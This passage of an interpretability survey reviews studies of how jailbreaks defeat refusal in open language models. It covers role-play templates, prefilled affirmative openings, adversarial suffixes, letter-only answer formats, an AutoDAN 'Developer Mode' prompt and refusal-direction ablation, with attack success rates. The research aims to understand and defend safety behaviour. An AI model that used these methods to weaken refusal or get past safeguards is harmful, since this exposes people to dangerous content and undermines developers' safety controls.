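The refusal features fell about four times as far in successful attacks as in failed ones, as the suppression account predicts. In Llama, the harm features hardly changed in either case, so most of the signal from the harmful content remained after the rewording. In Gemma, the harm features fell by almost half in successful attacks. Much of that fall was at the closing template tokens, where it might reflect the answer the model was about to give as much as the content of the request.

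A readable suffix that presents the request as fiction or satire also lowered the refusal features, by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word caused much of the drop. Suppressing the harm features after that word made little further difference. The word may have blocked the harm features' influence on refusal, but the refusal features may also have been so low already that they could hardly fall further.

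### From the request to the start of the reply

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the harm signal from the request to the point where the reply begins. They tested four role-play templates on 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and format. Refusal rates, averaged across the templates, ranged from 0% to 10.4% depending on the model and test set, compared with 41.0% to 99.4% without role play.

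At each position, they subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. If this difference is $r$ for plain requests and $\delta$ for the same requests inside a template, the share that survives is

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\delta^{\top}r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the plain difference at the start of the reply is (4, 0) and the role-play difference is (0.5, 0.3). The share retained is 2/16, or 0.125. The model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests along the original direction, but only an eighth as strongly.

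The AdvBench results below are averaged over the last quarter of the layers and include only requests that the model refused without role play.

| Model | At the request: answered | At the request: still refused | Start of reply: answered | Start of reply: still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
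| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | – | 0.07 | – |

("Answered" includes any reply that was not a refusal, even if it was harmless. Qwen3 never refused under role play, so it has no second group.)

The difference at the request was about as strong whether or not the attack worked, so it does not explain which attempts succeeded. At the start of the reply, the difference was two to three times as strong when the model still refused as when the attack worked. The pattern was the same on HarmBench. The gap also remained when Chowdhury and colleagues used the same reference for both groups and left out templates with few refusals.

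Even when the models still refused, about 30% or less of the original difference remained at the start of the reply. This would fit a threshold better than a steady relation between the signal and the models' behaviour.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the pattern "safety-relay attenuation", but warn that they have not identified a failure to pass information from one place to the other. Instructions placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request, so some of the high reading there is guaranteed. The persona and part of the scenario come before the request, however, and could have changed them. The comparison is also complicated by a short system prompt that Llama and Qwen received with the plain prompts but not with the role-play prompts. Gemma had no system prompt in either case and showed the same pattern.

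Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the loss matters by adding the missing difference back at the start of the reply. With the best layer and strength for each template, Llama 3.1 again refused every request that role play had unlocked. In Gemma and Qwen 2.5, the best settings restored refusal for 71% to 100% of these requests. But these settings added 1.5 to 3 times the missing amount, and the researchers chose them on the same requests they used for the test. In Qwen3, the repair raised refusal by 99 percentage points for one template and by 0.2 points for another.

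A later experiment used new requests and reversed the effect of the template's fictional scenario. Harmful answers fell by 13 to 72 percentage points across the four models. The models also refused more harmless requests, with increases of 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The reversal therefore restored refusal but not the ability to refuse only harmful requests.

The parts of a template also strengthen each other's effects. Across Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, plain requests got harmful answers 13.9% of the time. Adding only a persona raised this by 3.7 points, only a scenario by 5.4, and only the closing instructions by 12.5. Adding all three raised it by 66.3 points, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

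In Llama 3.1, much of the scenario's effect passed through three attention heads in one middle layer. When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs at the start of the reply with those from a prompt without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56.2 points. Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads did not have the same effect. The reverse replacement, which put the three heads' outputs from the scenario prompt into a prompt without the scenario, raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. These heads influence whether the model complies, but the experiment does not show that they normally carry the harm signal from the request to the refusal.

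## Which jailbreaks work by competing with refusal?

A model could stop refusing even if its refusal signal stays at full strength, if something else pushes it harder toward a different reply. This is the competition account, the main rival to the suppression account. The competing influence might be the model's tendency to continue a reply that opens with an agreement to help, or an instruction to answer in a format that leaves no room for a refusal.

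The accounts differ over what happens to the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. In a simplified case with two options, starting a refusal or starting an answer, the probability of refusal depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{answer}})}} .$$

An attack can lower $z_{\text{refuse}}$ or raise $z_{\text{answer}}$. In the invented example, the plain harmful request has a projection of 3.8 onto the refusal direction. Suppose that the refusal score equals this projection and that the answer score is 2.

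| Case | Refusal score | Answer score | Probability of refusal | After restoring the projection to 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.8 | 2 | 86% | 86% |
| Refusal signal falls | 0.4 | 2 | 17% | 86% |
| Refusal signal is outvoted | 3.8 | 7 | 4% | 4% |
| Both | 0.4 | 7 | 0.1% | 4% |

If other signals outweighed the refusal signal, that would contradict the suppression account, because the attack would succeed without lowering the projection. A third possibility is that the signal never rises, for instance because the prompt lacks whatever normally triggers refusal. The scores would then look like those in the second row, and restoring the signal would bring back refusal. This would fit the suppression account if it claims only that activation is low, but not if it claims that the attack actively lowers the signal.

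Only restoring the projection to its original value can distinguish between the accounts, because raising it to 9 would bring refusal back in 88% of cases even if the refusal signal had been outweighed rather than suppressed.

### Competing objectives

Before the work on refusal directions, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that many jailbreaks exploit "competing objectives". Developers train chat models to predict text, follow instructions and behave safely, and a prompt can make the first two goals conflict with the third. For example, an attacker can ask the model to begin its reply with words of agreement. Training rewards the model for following this harmless-looking instruction, and after those words, a refusal is unlikely in the text the model learned from. When Wei and colleagues asked for a neutral greeting instead, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers,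 so the content of the opening mattered.

Wei and colleagues proposed a second cause, "mismatched generalization". Models learn from a much wider range of text than their safety training covers, so a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it. The refusal signal would then probably never appear in the model's activations. Wei and colleagues had access only to the models' replies, so they could not check the activations.

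### Replies begun on the model's behalf

Prefill attacks are a good test of the competition account because they leave the request unchanged. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a preprint by independent researcher Alex Kwon, mostly studies four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, prefilling a short affirmative opening cut refusals of AdvBench requests from 100% to 3%. The attack was weaker in two larger models. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3 14B.

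Kwon trained a probe to read harmfulness at the last prompt token. Requests that the four small models answered under attack averaged 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as harmful requests without the attack. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, harmless requests scored 0.055. As Kwon points out, the attack could not have changed these scores, because they were taken at a token before the forced opening. But they do show that the models clearly represented the harm in requests they went on to answer.

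A prefill attack also cannot change the projection onto the refusal direction at the template tokens before the reply. Prefill attacks therefore contradict any version of the suppression account in which the projection falls at the end of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues measured it. The account can still hold if the projection falls later, over the prefilled opening or the first tokens after it.

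With a weaker opening, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 29 of 70 harmful requests and refused the other 41. It tended to refuse the requests with higher harm scores, though the relation was modest (an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance). This is some evidence that the opening competes with the pressure to refuse. Harmfulness still seemed to make refusal more likely, but a stronger opening could outweigh it.

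To find out where the attack takes effect, Kwon added the harmfulness direction back at different points in the forced opening and the next 18 tokens of the reply. Adding it over the first half of this stretch raised refusals from 3% to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over the second half, when the model had already written several words of an answer, gave only 6%, even at double strength.

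The "first half" includes the forced opening. When Kwon added the direction only to the tokens the model generated itself, refusals stayed at 3% or less, so the direction has to be present at the forced words. Continuing to add it over the next few tokens strengthens the effect.

Some of the recovery came simply from disturbing the model. In the main comparison, the harmfulness direction restored refusal for 48% of requests. Random directions of the same length restored it for 14% on average, though individual ones ranged from 0% to 60%. On new requests, the figures were 42% for the harmfulness direction and 13% for random directions. Kwon also found that replacing the entire activation at the start of the reply with an average from harmful prompts restored refusal completely, but discarded this result because an average from harmless prompts did the same.

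Another intervention worked better. Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's activations while it was refusing and while it was complying under attack, then added this difference early in the reply. Refusals of new harmful requests rose to 74%, compared with 0% for a random control vector of the same length. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. But the vector comes partly from activations recorded while the model was writing refusals, so adding it could make the model refuse regardless of what had prevented refusal before.

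### Ordinary continuation or suppression?

Kwon next tested whether the reply depends on continued attention to the forced opening. Blocking this attention during the first nine generated tokens raised refusals from 3% to 24% and cut harmful content from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt resulted in 1% refusals and 50% harmful content. Later in the reply, blocking attention to the opening had almost no effect.

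Kwon concludes that the attack works mainly through ordinary continuation, the tendency of any language model to carry on from the text so far, and that chat models fall back on refusing when that continuation is disrupted. The main evidence is the same test on base models, which have no trained refusal for the opening to suppress. Blocking early attention to the opening still reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% in the 1.5B base model and from 68% to 30% in the 7B one, while the controls stayed at 64% and 66%.

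The base-model results are good evidence that continuation alone can make harmful text depend on the opening, but they cannot show whether the opening also lowers a refusal signal in chat models, which do have one. The chat models' results are consistent with this possibility. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, most attacks still avoided a refusal after the block. In the 7B chat model, the block reduced harmful content but did not increase refusals. Kwon also found that in the 1.5B chat model, about 24% of the probability taken from the compliant continuation went to refusal words, compared with 3% in the base model, and treats this as a small effect of safety training.

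At the start of the reply, the projection onto the harmfulness direction was 2.80 without the attack and 0.22 with it, which looks like suppression. A forced opening about a harmless topic lowered it further, to −0.82, so Kwon attributes the drop to the words at that position. But these harmless openings also prevented nearly all refusals, so the control doesn't rule out suppression. The projection onto the refusal direction does not fall before the reply begins, but Kwon did not track it after that, so we don't know whether it falls later.

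A model's tendency to continue what it has started can also strengthen a refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which Haiku refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb because the word was spelled out letter by letter. After starting to refuse, the model said it would not help create explosives, which nobody had asked for. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features partway through the sentence, the model named bomb detection instead. Anthropic calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that a model's first few words commit it to refusing or complying.

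Reasoning models can write such an opening themselves. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models and found that fixing the chain of thought made refusal much more predictable. In distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. Removing refusal directions increased harmful compliance, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models and with some loss of general ability.

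### Continuation heads and safety heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for the pressures to continue and to refuse in separate attention heads. They compared prompts that differed only in whether an affirmative opening came at the end of the user's request or just after the marker that ends the user's turn, where it became the start of the model's reply.

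Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers to the first version. The second version had an attack success rate of 16% on AdvBench, 26% on JailbreakBench and 58% on a third set, MaliciousInstruct. Qwen 2.5 7B gave some harmful answers to both versions but many more to the second, which had a 68% success rate on MaliciousInstruct. Because the wording stayed the same, the increase must come from where the opening appears.

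To find the heads involved, Deng and colleagues ran the prompt that the model refused, swapped in one head's output from the successful attack, and measured how much the predicted next token changed. They then switched off the ten most influential heads one at a time during the attack. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often. The table shows what happened in Llama 2 when they changed three heads of one type together.

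| Change | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 24.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads off | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads off | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads off | 15.6% | 23.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

(Attack success rate. Amplified heads have five times their normal output. The paper gives the JailbreakBench baseline as both 24% and 26%.)

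Deng and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because continuation conflicts with safety. Switching heads off is the more relevant test, since it shows what they contribute during a normal attack. The safety heads clearly hindered the attack. The continuation heads helped it, but most successful attacks still worked without them. Some of the contrast also comes from the method, because Deng and colleagues sorted the heads by their effect on attack success.

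Amplifying the heads has much larger effects, but it pushes them well outside their normal range, and Deng and colleagues did not amplify random heads for comparison. They also scored only the first 32 tokens of each reply, using fixed rules, so a reply garbled by the intervention might have counted as a success.

The safety heads seem to have different roles in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether each request was harmful, using a task similar to Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test. Switching off the safety heads reduced Llama 2's recognition of harmful requests from 89.0% to 51.5%. Switching them off made no difference in Qwen 2.5, but amplifying them reduced recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues infer that these heads help Llama 2 to recognise harm but produce refusals in Qwen 2.5, where amplifying them turns a correct "Yes" into a "No".

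They did not measure the refusal direction, so their results cannot show whether the attack lowers the refusal signal or overrides it with a stronger competing signal. *JailbreakLens* comes closer to showing the second, since in some cases its refusal head was unchanged while its agreement head became stronger. But heads that oppose refusal can also suppress it directly. The heads that Yin, Leong and colleagues found at the end of a chain of thought lower the refusal score itself. The template text there is the same for harmful and harmless requests, but the score drops only for harmful ones, which suggests that these heads respond to something earlier in the text.

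### Answers limited to a single letter

Demanding a particular format can compete with refusal without any words of agreement. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question in its original form, with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the answer, and in an open-ended form without the options.

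Llama refused about 10% of the time in the open-ended format, and Qwen3 about 1%. In the letter format, both almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused in most of its ten open-ended attempts. This shows that changing the format can remove a refusal, though it is only loosely a jailbreak, because the model just chooses among options that the user supplied.

The instruction to give only a letter mattered more than the options. On questions that Llama usually refused, when the prompt contained only the question and the options, the reply had about a 50% chance of starting with "I", Llama's usual refusal opening. Adding the letter instruction cut this to about 5% and raised the chance of the correct letter to about 75%. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question, without the letter instruction, left most of the refusal in place.

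Epifantsev and colleagues also measured the refusal direction at layer 11 of Llama 3.1:

| Prompt | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | 0.34 |
| Usually refused WMDP questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, letter format | about 0.035 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |

The letter format lowered the signal almost to the harmless level. The signal seems never to have been raised, although even the open-ended questions raised it only weakly, and longer activations could explain part of the difference. The two formats also had different system prompts, so the letter instruction may not be the only cause. In Qwen3, all the values were close to zero and the model refused few questions, so that result is at most suggestive.

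The order of events in Llama fits this reading. The value along the refusal direction was already low at layer 11, before the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18. If the letter became more likely than a refusal only at the output, that would not explain the earlier low value.

Epifantsev and colleagues tested for competition by removing the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of opening with a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. This is some evidence of competition, but refusal stayed far below the 50% seen without the letter instruction. The test was fairly weak, because the correct letter still had a probability of about 65%. The removed heads were in layers 24 to 31, too late to have caused the low signal at layer 11. In Qwen3, removing the equivalent heads did not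 bring refusal back.

Epifantsev and colleagues report that removing the refusal direction barely changed which letter Llama chose, as expected if the refusal signal was already almost absent. They don't report the opposite intervention, restoring the projection in letter-format prompts to its value in open-ended prompts. That would show more clearly whether Llama answers because the signal is weak or because the prompt instructs it to reply with a letter.

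## Is there one mechanism or several?

The jailbreaks described so far do not all seem to work the same way. Adversarial suffixes draw attention away from the request, persuasion attacks can make the request look harmless to the model, and prefill attacks leave the activations at the end of the prompt unchanged. Whether this counts against the suppression account depends on what "one mechanism" means. It could mean that refusal has only one direction, that every jailbreak lowers the activation along that direction, or that every jailbreak does so by the same route, starting with the same change in earlier layers.

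How many refusal directions a model has, whether every jailbreak suppresses them, and how each jailbreak does so are separate questions. A model might have five refusal directions, and every jailbreak might suppress all five. It might have one direction that some jailbreaks don't affect. Or all jailbreaks might suppress the same direction, but by different routes. The "universal mechanism" that Yu and colleagues propose requires only that jailbreaks have a common effect on the refusal direction, so evidence that they produce this effect by different routes does not refute it.

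### Several directions can control refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to stop refusal in many models. Their difference-in-means method gives only one vector for each layer and token position, so it could have missed others that work too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for others in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and ablating it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing answers to harmless ones.

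Ablating the new directions stopped refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 52.8%, while ablating the new direction lowered it only to 56.7%. The difference-in-means direction therefore probably includes some things that are not needed for refusal.

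Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They describe such a region as a cone:

$$\big\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero}\big\}.$$

The vectors $b_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and $N$ is the dimension of the cone. If $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the cone contains every direction between them, such as (0.6, 0.8). It does not contain (0.6, −0.8), which would strengthen one part of the refusal signal and weaken the other.

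To test each cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured how often ablating each one produced harmful answers. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but five is not an exact count of a model's refusal directions, because the weakest directions became much less effective as the dimension grew. Performance fell faster in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones, and in Gemma 2 2B it dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

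A cone can also appear when there is only one refusal direction. Suppose this direction lies halfway between $b_1$ and $b_2$, a harmful request has a projection of 3.8 onto it, and the model complies whenever the projection falls below 2. Ablating $b_1$ alone removes half of the projection and leaves 1.9, so the model complies. The same is true of $b_2$, and every direction between them removes at least as much. All of them control refusal because they overlap with the same direction. This explanation works less well for a five-dimensional cone, where ablating one of five equal parts would leave 80% of the projection.

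### When are two directions independent?

A stricter test is to look for a refusal direction that is perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found one, but the two directions were not independent, since ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

Ablating one direction can change a later activation along a perpendicular direction, because later layers can mix the two. Suppose that an activation is (3, 2) and the next layer adds the second coordinate to the first, giving (5, 2). If a researcher ablates the second coordinate before that layer, the activation becomes (3, 0) and the layer leaves it unchanged. The first coordinate is then 3 instead of 5.

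Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define two directions $u$ and $v$ as representationally independent if ablating one does not change how strongly the activations express the other, at any layer:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } v}, u\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without } u}, v\big) \quad \text{for every layer } l.$$

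They searched for directions that come close to meeting this condition, both with the difference-in-means direction and with each other, and found several. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the one before, but ablating any of them still produced harmful answers significantly more often than ablating a random vector did.

In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional independent direction removed. With four removed, it exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction, and further gains were small. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions affect partly different things, since removing a second or third copy of a single signal should add little.

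Finding refusal directions that leave each other unchanged is limited evidence that the model has several separate mechanisms for refusing, because those directions can still feed into the same later step that starts a refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also fitted every direction to the same set of example replies, which they had produced by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

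Prompts can weaken at least one of these extra directions. Wollschläger and colleagues made adversarial suffixes that weaken the first independent direction in Gemma 2 2B, and the suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. But they designed the suffixes to do this, so the result does not show that ordinary jailbreaks also weaken that direction.

Having several directions is also different from having one signal at many layers. An informal replication on Llama 3.1 8B ablated a separate difference-in-means direction at each of the 32 layers, then at every layer except 12, whose direction is the most effective on its own. Refusal phrases disappeared from 97% of replies with all 32 layers ablated and from 98% with layer 12 left out, so ablation at layer 12 is not necessary. The residual stream is a running sum, so neighbouring layers carry much of the same signal,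 and removing it at the other 31 leaves little for layer 12 to pass on.

### Can a probe recognise success on a new attack?

If all jailbreaks succeed through the same internal change, a probe trained to predict success on some attacks should also work on others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. The paper reports 10,800 jailbreak attempts, but according to an appendix, 300 of these are the original requests with no attack applied.

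They ran the prompts on five models and used HarmBench's classifier to judge the replies. They then trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Median attack success rate | Best attack's success rate | Probe accuracy on known attacks |
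|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | over 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | over 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | over 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | at least 70% |
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | at least 70% |

Kirch and colleagues next took the ten most successful attacks and trained new probes, leaving out one attack each time. Accuracy on the omitted attack was often below chance, and few probes exceeded 80%, though results for Ministral were consistently better. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

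The probes may have failed for another reason. Attacks differ greatly in how often they succeed, so a probe can do well just by identifying which attack a prompt uses. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and attack B on 10 of 100. A probe that predicts success for every A prompt and failure for every B prompt is right 90% of the time, without learning anything about why either attack works. On a new attack C, it will make much the same prediction for every prompt, depending on whether C looks more like A or B. If it predicts success every time and C works on 30% of requests, its accuracy is 30%.

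Kirch and colleagues used the same 300 requests for every attack, so the probes could not rely on the topic of the request, but they could still rely on the style of the attack. To rule this out, the researchers would need to train probes on equal numbers of successes and failures from each attack. They also did not test the simplest alternative, predicting success from the projection onto the refusal direction alone. If that method transferred to new attacks, the trained probes' failure to transfer would be only weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

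Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour on 100 plain harmful requests. With a linear probe, they added the same vector at every token. With a non-linear probe, they adjusted each activation step by step until the probe's prediction had moved by a set amount. The best non-linear probes were more effective than the linear ones, both at making models comply and at making them refuse. Kirch and colleagues conclude that the relevant features are non-linear.

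The two methods differ in more than linearity. The non-linear method tailors the change to each activation, while the linear method makes the same change everywhere, and this alone could make the non-linear method more effective. The test also used plain requests, so it shows that the probes found something that affects compliance, but not that each jailbreak works by changing it. Kirch and colleagues say there might be universal features that their probes could not detect.

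### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts can hide differences between individual jailbreaks. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore ask what would have to change for one particular jailbreak to fail. Their method, LOCA, compares a successful jailbreak with the plain version of the same request, which the model refused. It works with one layer at a time:

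1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request. The template tokens after the request pair up directly. Because the jailbreak is usually longer, LOCA repeats tokens from the plain request until the lengths agree.
2. Estimate, for every token and every sparse autoencoder feature, how much copying that feature's value from the plain request would bring the model's prediction for the first word of its reply closer to a refusal.
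3. Make the single change with the largest estimated effect, at one token and along one feature.
4. Run the rest of the model again, recalculate the estimates and repeat.

For the second step, let $h_i$ be the jailbreak's activation at token $i$, $h'_i$ the matching activation from the plain request, and $v$ a feature's vector. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at token $i$ of the gap (KL divergence) between the two first-token predictions. The estimated change in this gap is

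$$d(i, v) = \big(g_i^{\top} v\big)\,\big((h'_i - h_i)^{\top} v\big).$$

The first factor is how sensitive the gap is to the feature, and the second is how much the feature would change. If a feature has a sensitivity of −0.4 and would change by 1.5, the estimate is −0.6. If another has a sensitivity of −2 but would change by only 0.1, the estimate is −0.2, so LOCA changes the first one. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates correlated well with the actual changes (0.81), though less so in the earliest layer. LOCA changes a feature using the restoration described in the first section, but applies it to one feature at one token instead of to the refusal direction everywhere.

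Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on successful jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' collection, with up to 20 changes per prompt.

| Model | Where LOCA generally restores refusal | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Early layers | 6–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | By layer 10 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | From layer 36 | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B | By layer 22 | 10 |

Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. One is Yeo and colleagues' method for selecting features, and the other is Lee, Breck and Arditi's method for finding early features that strengthen the refusal direction later on. Both average their estimates over tokens and choose all the features at once, and LOCA performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja made it do the same. The comparison is a little unfair because neither earlier method was designed to explain single jailbreaks, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both.

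The positions in the prompt where changes are useful depend on the layer. At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's text. By layer 15, it favoured the template tokens, and many of its other changes were at punctuation marks. This fits the earlier evidence that the refusal signal forms from the content of the request and collects at the end of the prompt.

### A case study and its limits

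Kumar and Ahuja examined one jailbreak in detail, an AutoDAN prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B to act in a privileged "Developer Mode". The model then answered a request about acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 were enough to restore refusal: strengthening a feature that is usually active after harmful requests (at a template token) and weakening one that is usually active after requests for computer code (at a punctuation mark).

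Kumar and Ahuja infer that the attack weakened a refusal signal and also made the request resemble a harmless coding question. Only the first effect is direct suppression. The second could lower the refusal signal indirectly or strengthen a competing tendency to answer. Measuring the projection onto the refusal direction before and after each change would help separate these possibilities, but they do not report this measurement.

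The explanation was less clear at layer 3. Refusal returned after five changes, most of which weakened features associated with ordinary text, such as newsletters or descriptions of companies. The last change strengthened a feature that is usually active on harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread this feature.

LOCA also relies heavily on the first token of the reply. It counts refusal as restored when the most likely first token matches the first token of the original refusal. But a successful jailbreak can begin with the same word as a refusal, either because the model refuses and then answers anyway or because the prompt asks for an opening that starts with that word. The first word was the same in 10.0% of Llama's pairs and 5.5% of Gemma 2's. In these cases, LOCA has little difference to correct and can count refusal as restored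 while the model is still complying.

As a check, Kumar and Ahuja generated full replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks. At every layer tested, HarmBench's classifier labeled fewer replies harmful after LOCA than after either earlier method. But Kumar and Ahuja made all 20 changes before generating the replies, so the result does not confirm that six changes are enough to prevent a harmful answer.

The matching step raises a more basic problem, because LOCA worked just as well when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the user's text at random. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry a similar safety signal, so copying from any of them works. If so, LOCA finds a small set of changes that is sufficient to restore refusal, but those changes may not show what the jailbreak changed at a particular token. Two jailbreaks with different LOCA explanations might therefore have more in common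 than they appear to.

### Features an attack leaves active

A component can matter for refusal without being the one that an attack suppresses. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied this with transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but instead of rewriting an activation they reproduce what an MLP does to it, using a few active features from a large set. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the input drives it, or because other active features hold it down. Swain and Dutta measure the second effect as

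$$\text{suppression of } f = \sum_{s} |w_{s \to f}|\,a_s,$$

where the sum covers the active features $s$ that push against $f$, $a_s$ is how active each one is, and $w_{s \to f}$ is the strength of its influence.

They selected 50 candidate safety features in each of five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They then set each feature to zero while the model processed harmful requests it had refused. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer, and the most important single feature did so in 82.5% of trials. To see what happens in a real attack, they used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the models complied, then compared the features on the two versions. The table shows four of the ten features they report for Gemma 3 4B:

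| Feature | Refusals lost when set to zero | Suppression under attack, relative to before | Change in activation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| In layer 28 | 71.7% | 2.3 times | −33% |
| In layer 29 | 58.3% | 2.1 times | −28% |
| In layer 27 | 59.9% | 1.8 times | −23% |
| In layer 33 | 82.5% | 0.92 times | +16% |

The feature in layer 33 had the largest effect on refusal, yet it became more active under the attack. The attack could still succeed if refusal needs several features at once and the attack suppressed some of the others.

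The falls in the other rows are weaker evidence. Swain and Dutta chose requests on which each feature was especially active, so its activity would probably fall somewhat on almost any rewritten version. Like Yu and colleagues, they report no comparison with failed attacks. The rise in layer 33 is more convincing because choosing requests this way favors a fall.

Restoring one feature rarely undid an attack. In Gemma 2 2B, a base model, it brought refusal back in 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on a distributed set of features. But only three of the ten features tested had lost activation on the rewritten prompts, and restoring each of these reversed the attack in 10% to 25% of cases. The highest rate, 30%, came from a feature that had become more active, so restoring it meant reducing its activation. Some of the refusals may therefore have returned simply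 because the intervention disturbed the model.

### Many routes to one direction

Defenders of the suppression account can reply that different routes may still lead to the same place. Jailbreaks might change different features in early layers and all end by lowering the same refusal direction. In this invented example, the projection at the end of the prompt is the strength of the harm signal at the request, multiplied by the share of it that reaches the end:

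| Prompt | Harm signal at the request | Share passed on | Projection at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3.8 | 100% | 3.8 |
| Persuasion attack | 0.8 | 100% | 0.8 |
| Adversarial suffix | 3.8 | 20% | 0.76 |
| Prefill attack | 3.8 | 100% | 3.8 |

The persuasion attack and the suffix have almost the same effect on the projection onto the refusal direction, although they change different things. A probe trained to detect a weak harm signal would miss the suffix, while one that measured the projection would detect both. Neither would detect the prefill attack, which acts after the prompt ends.

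Some evidence supports this picture. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions for different categories of harm are much more alike than the harmfulness directions for the same categories. Yeo and colleagues roughly halved the activity of refusal features by suppressing harm features. Kumar and Ahuja report that Lee, Breck and Arditi found early features that raise the projection onto the refusal direction in later layers and cause refusals, though on only three hand-picked prompts. Yu and colleagues stopped four different attacks by restoring a single component, subject to the reservations already noted about how they restored it.

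Swain and Dutta's distributed features are also compatible with the idea that the routes meet in one refusal signal. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, all the candidates were in layers 29 to 35. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions only from the first 80% of layers, so these features come after the point where the routes would meet. They might be part of how the model turns that signal into a written refusal.

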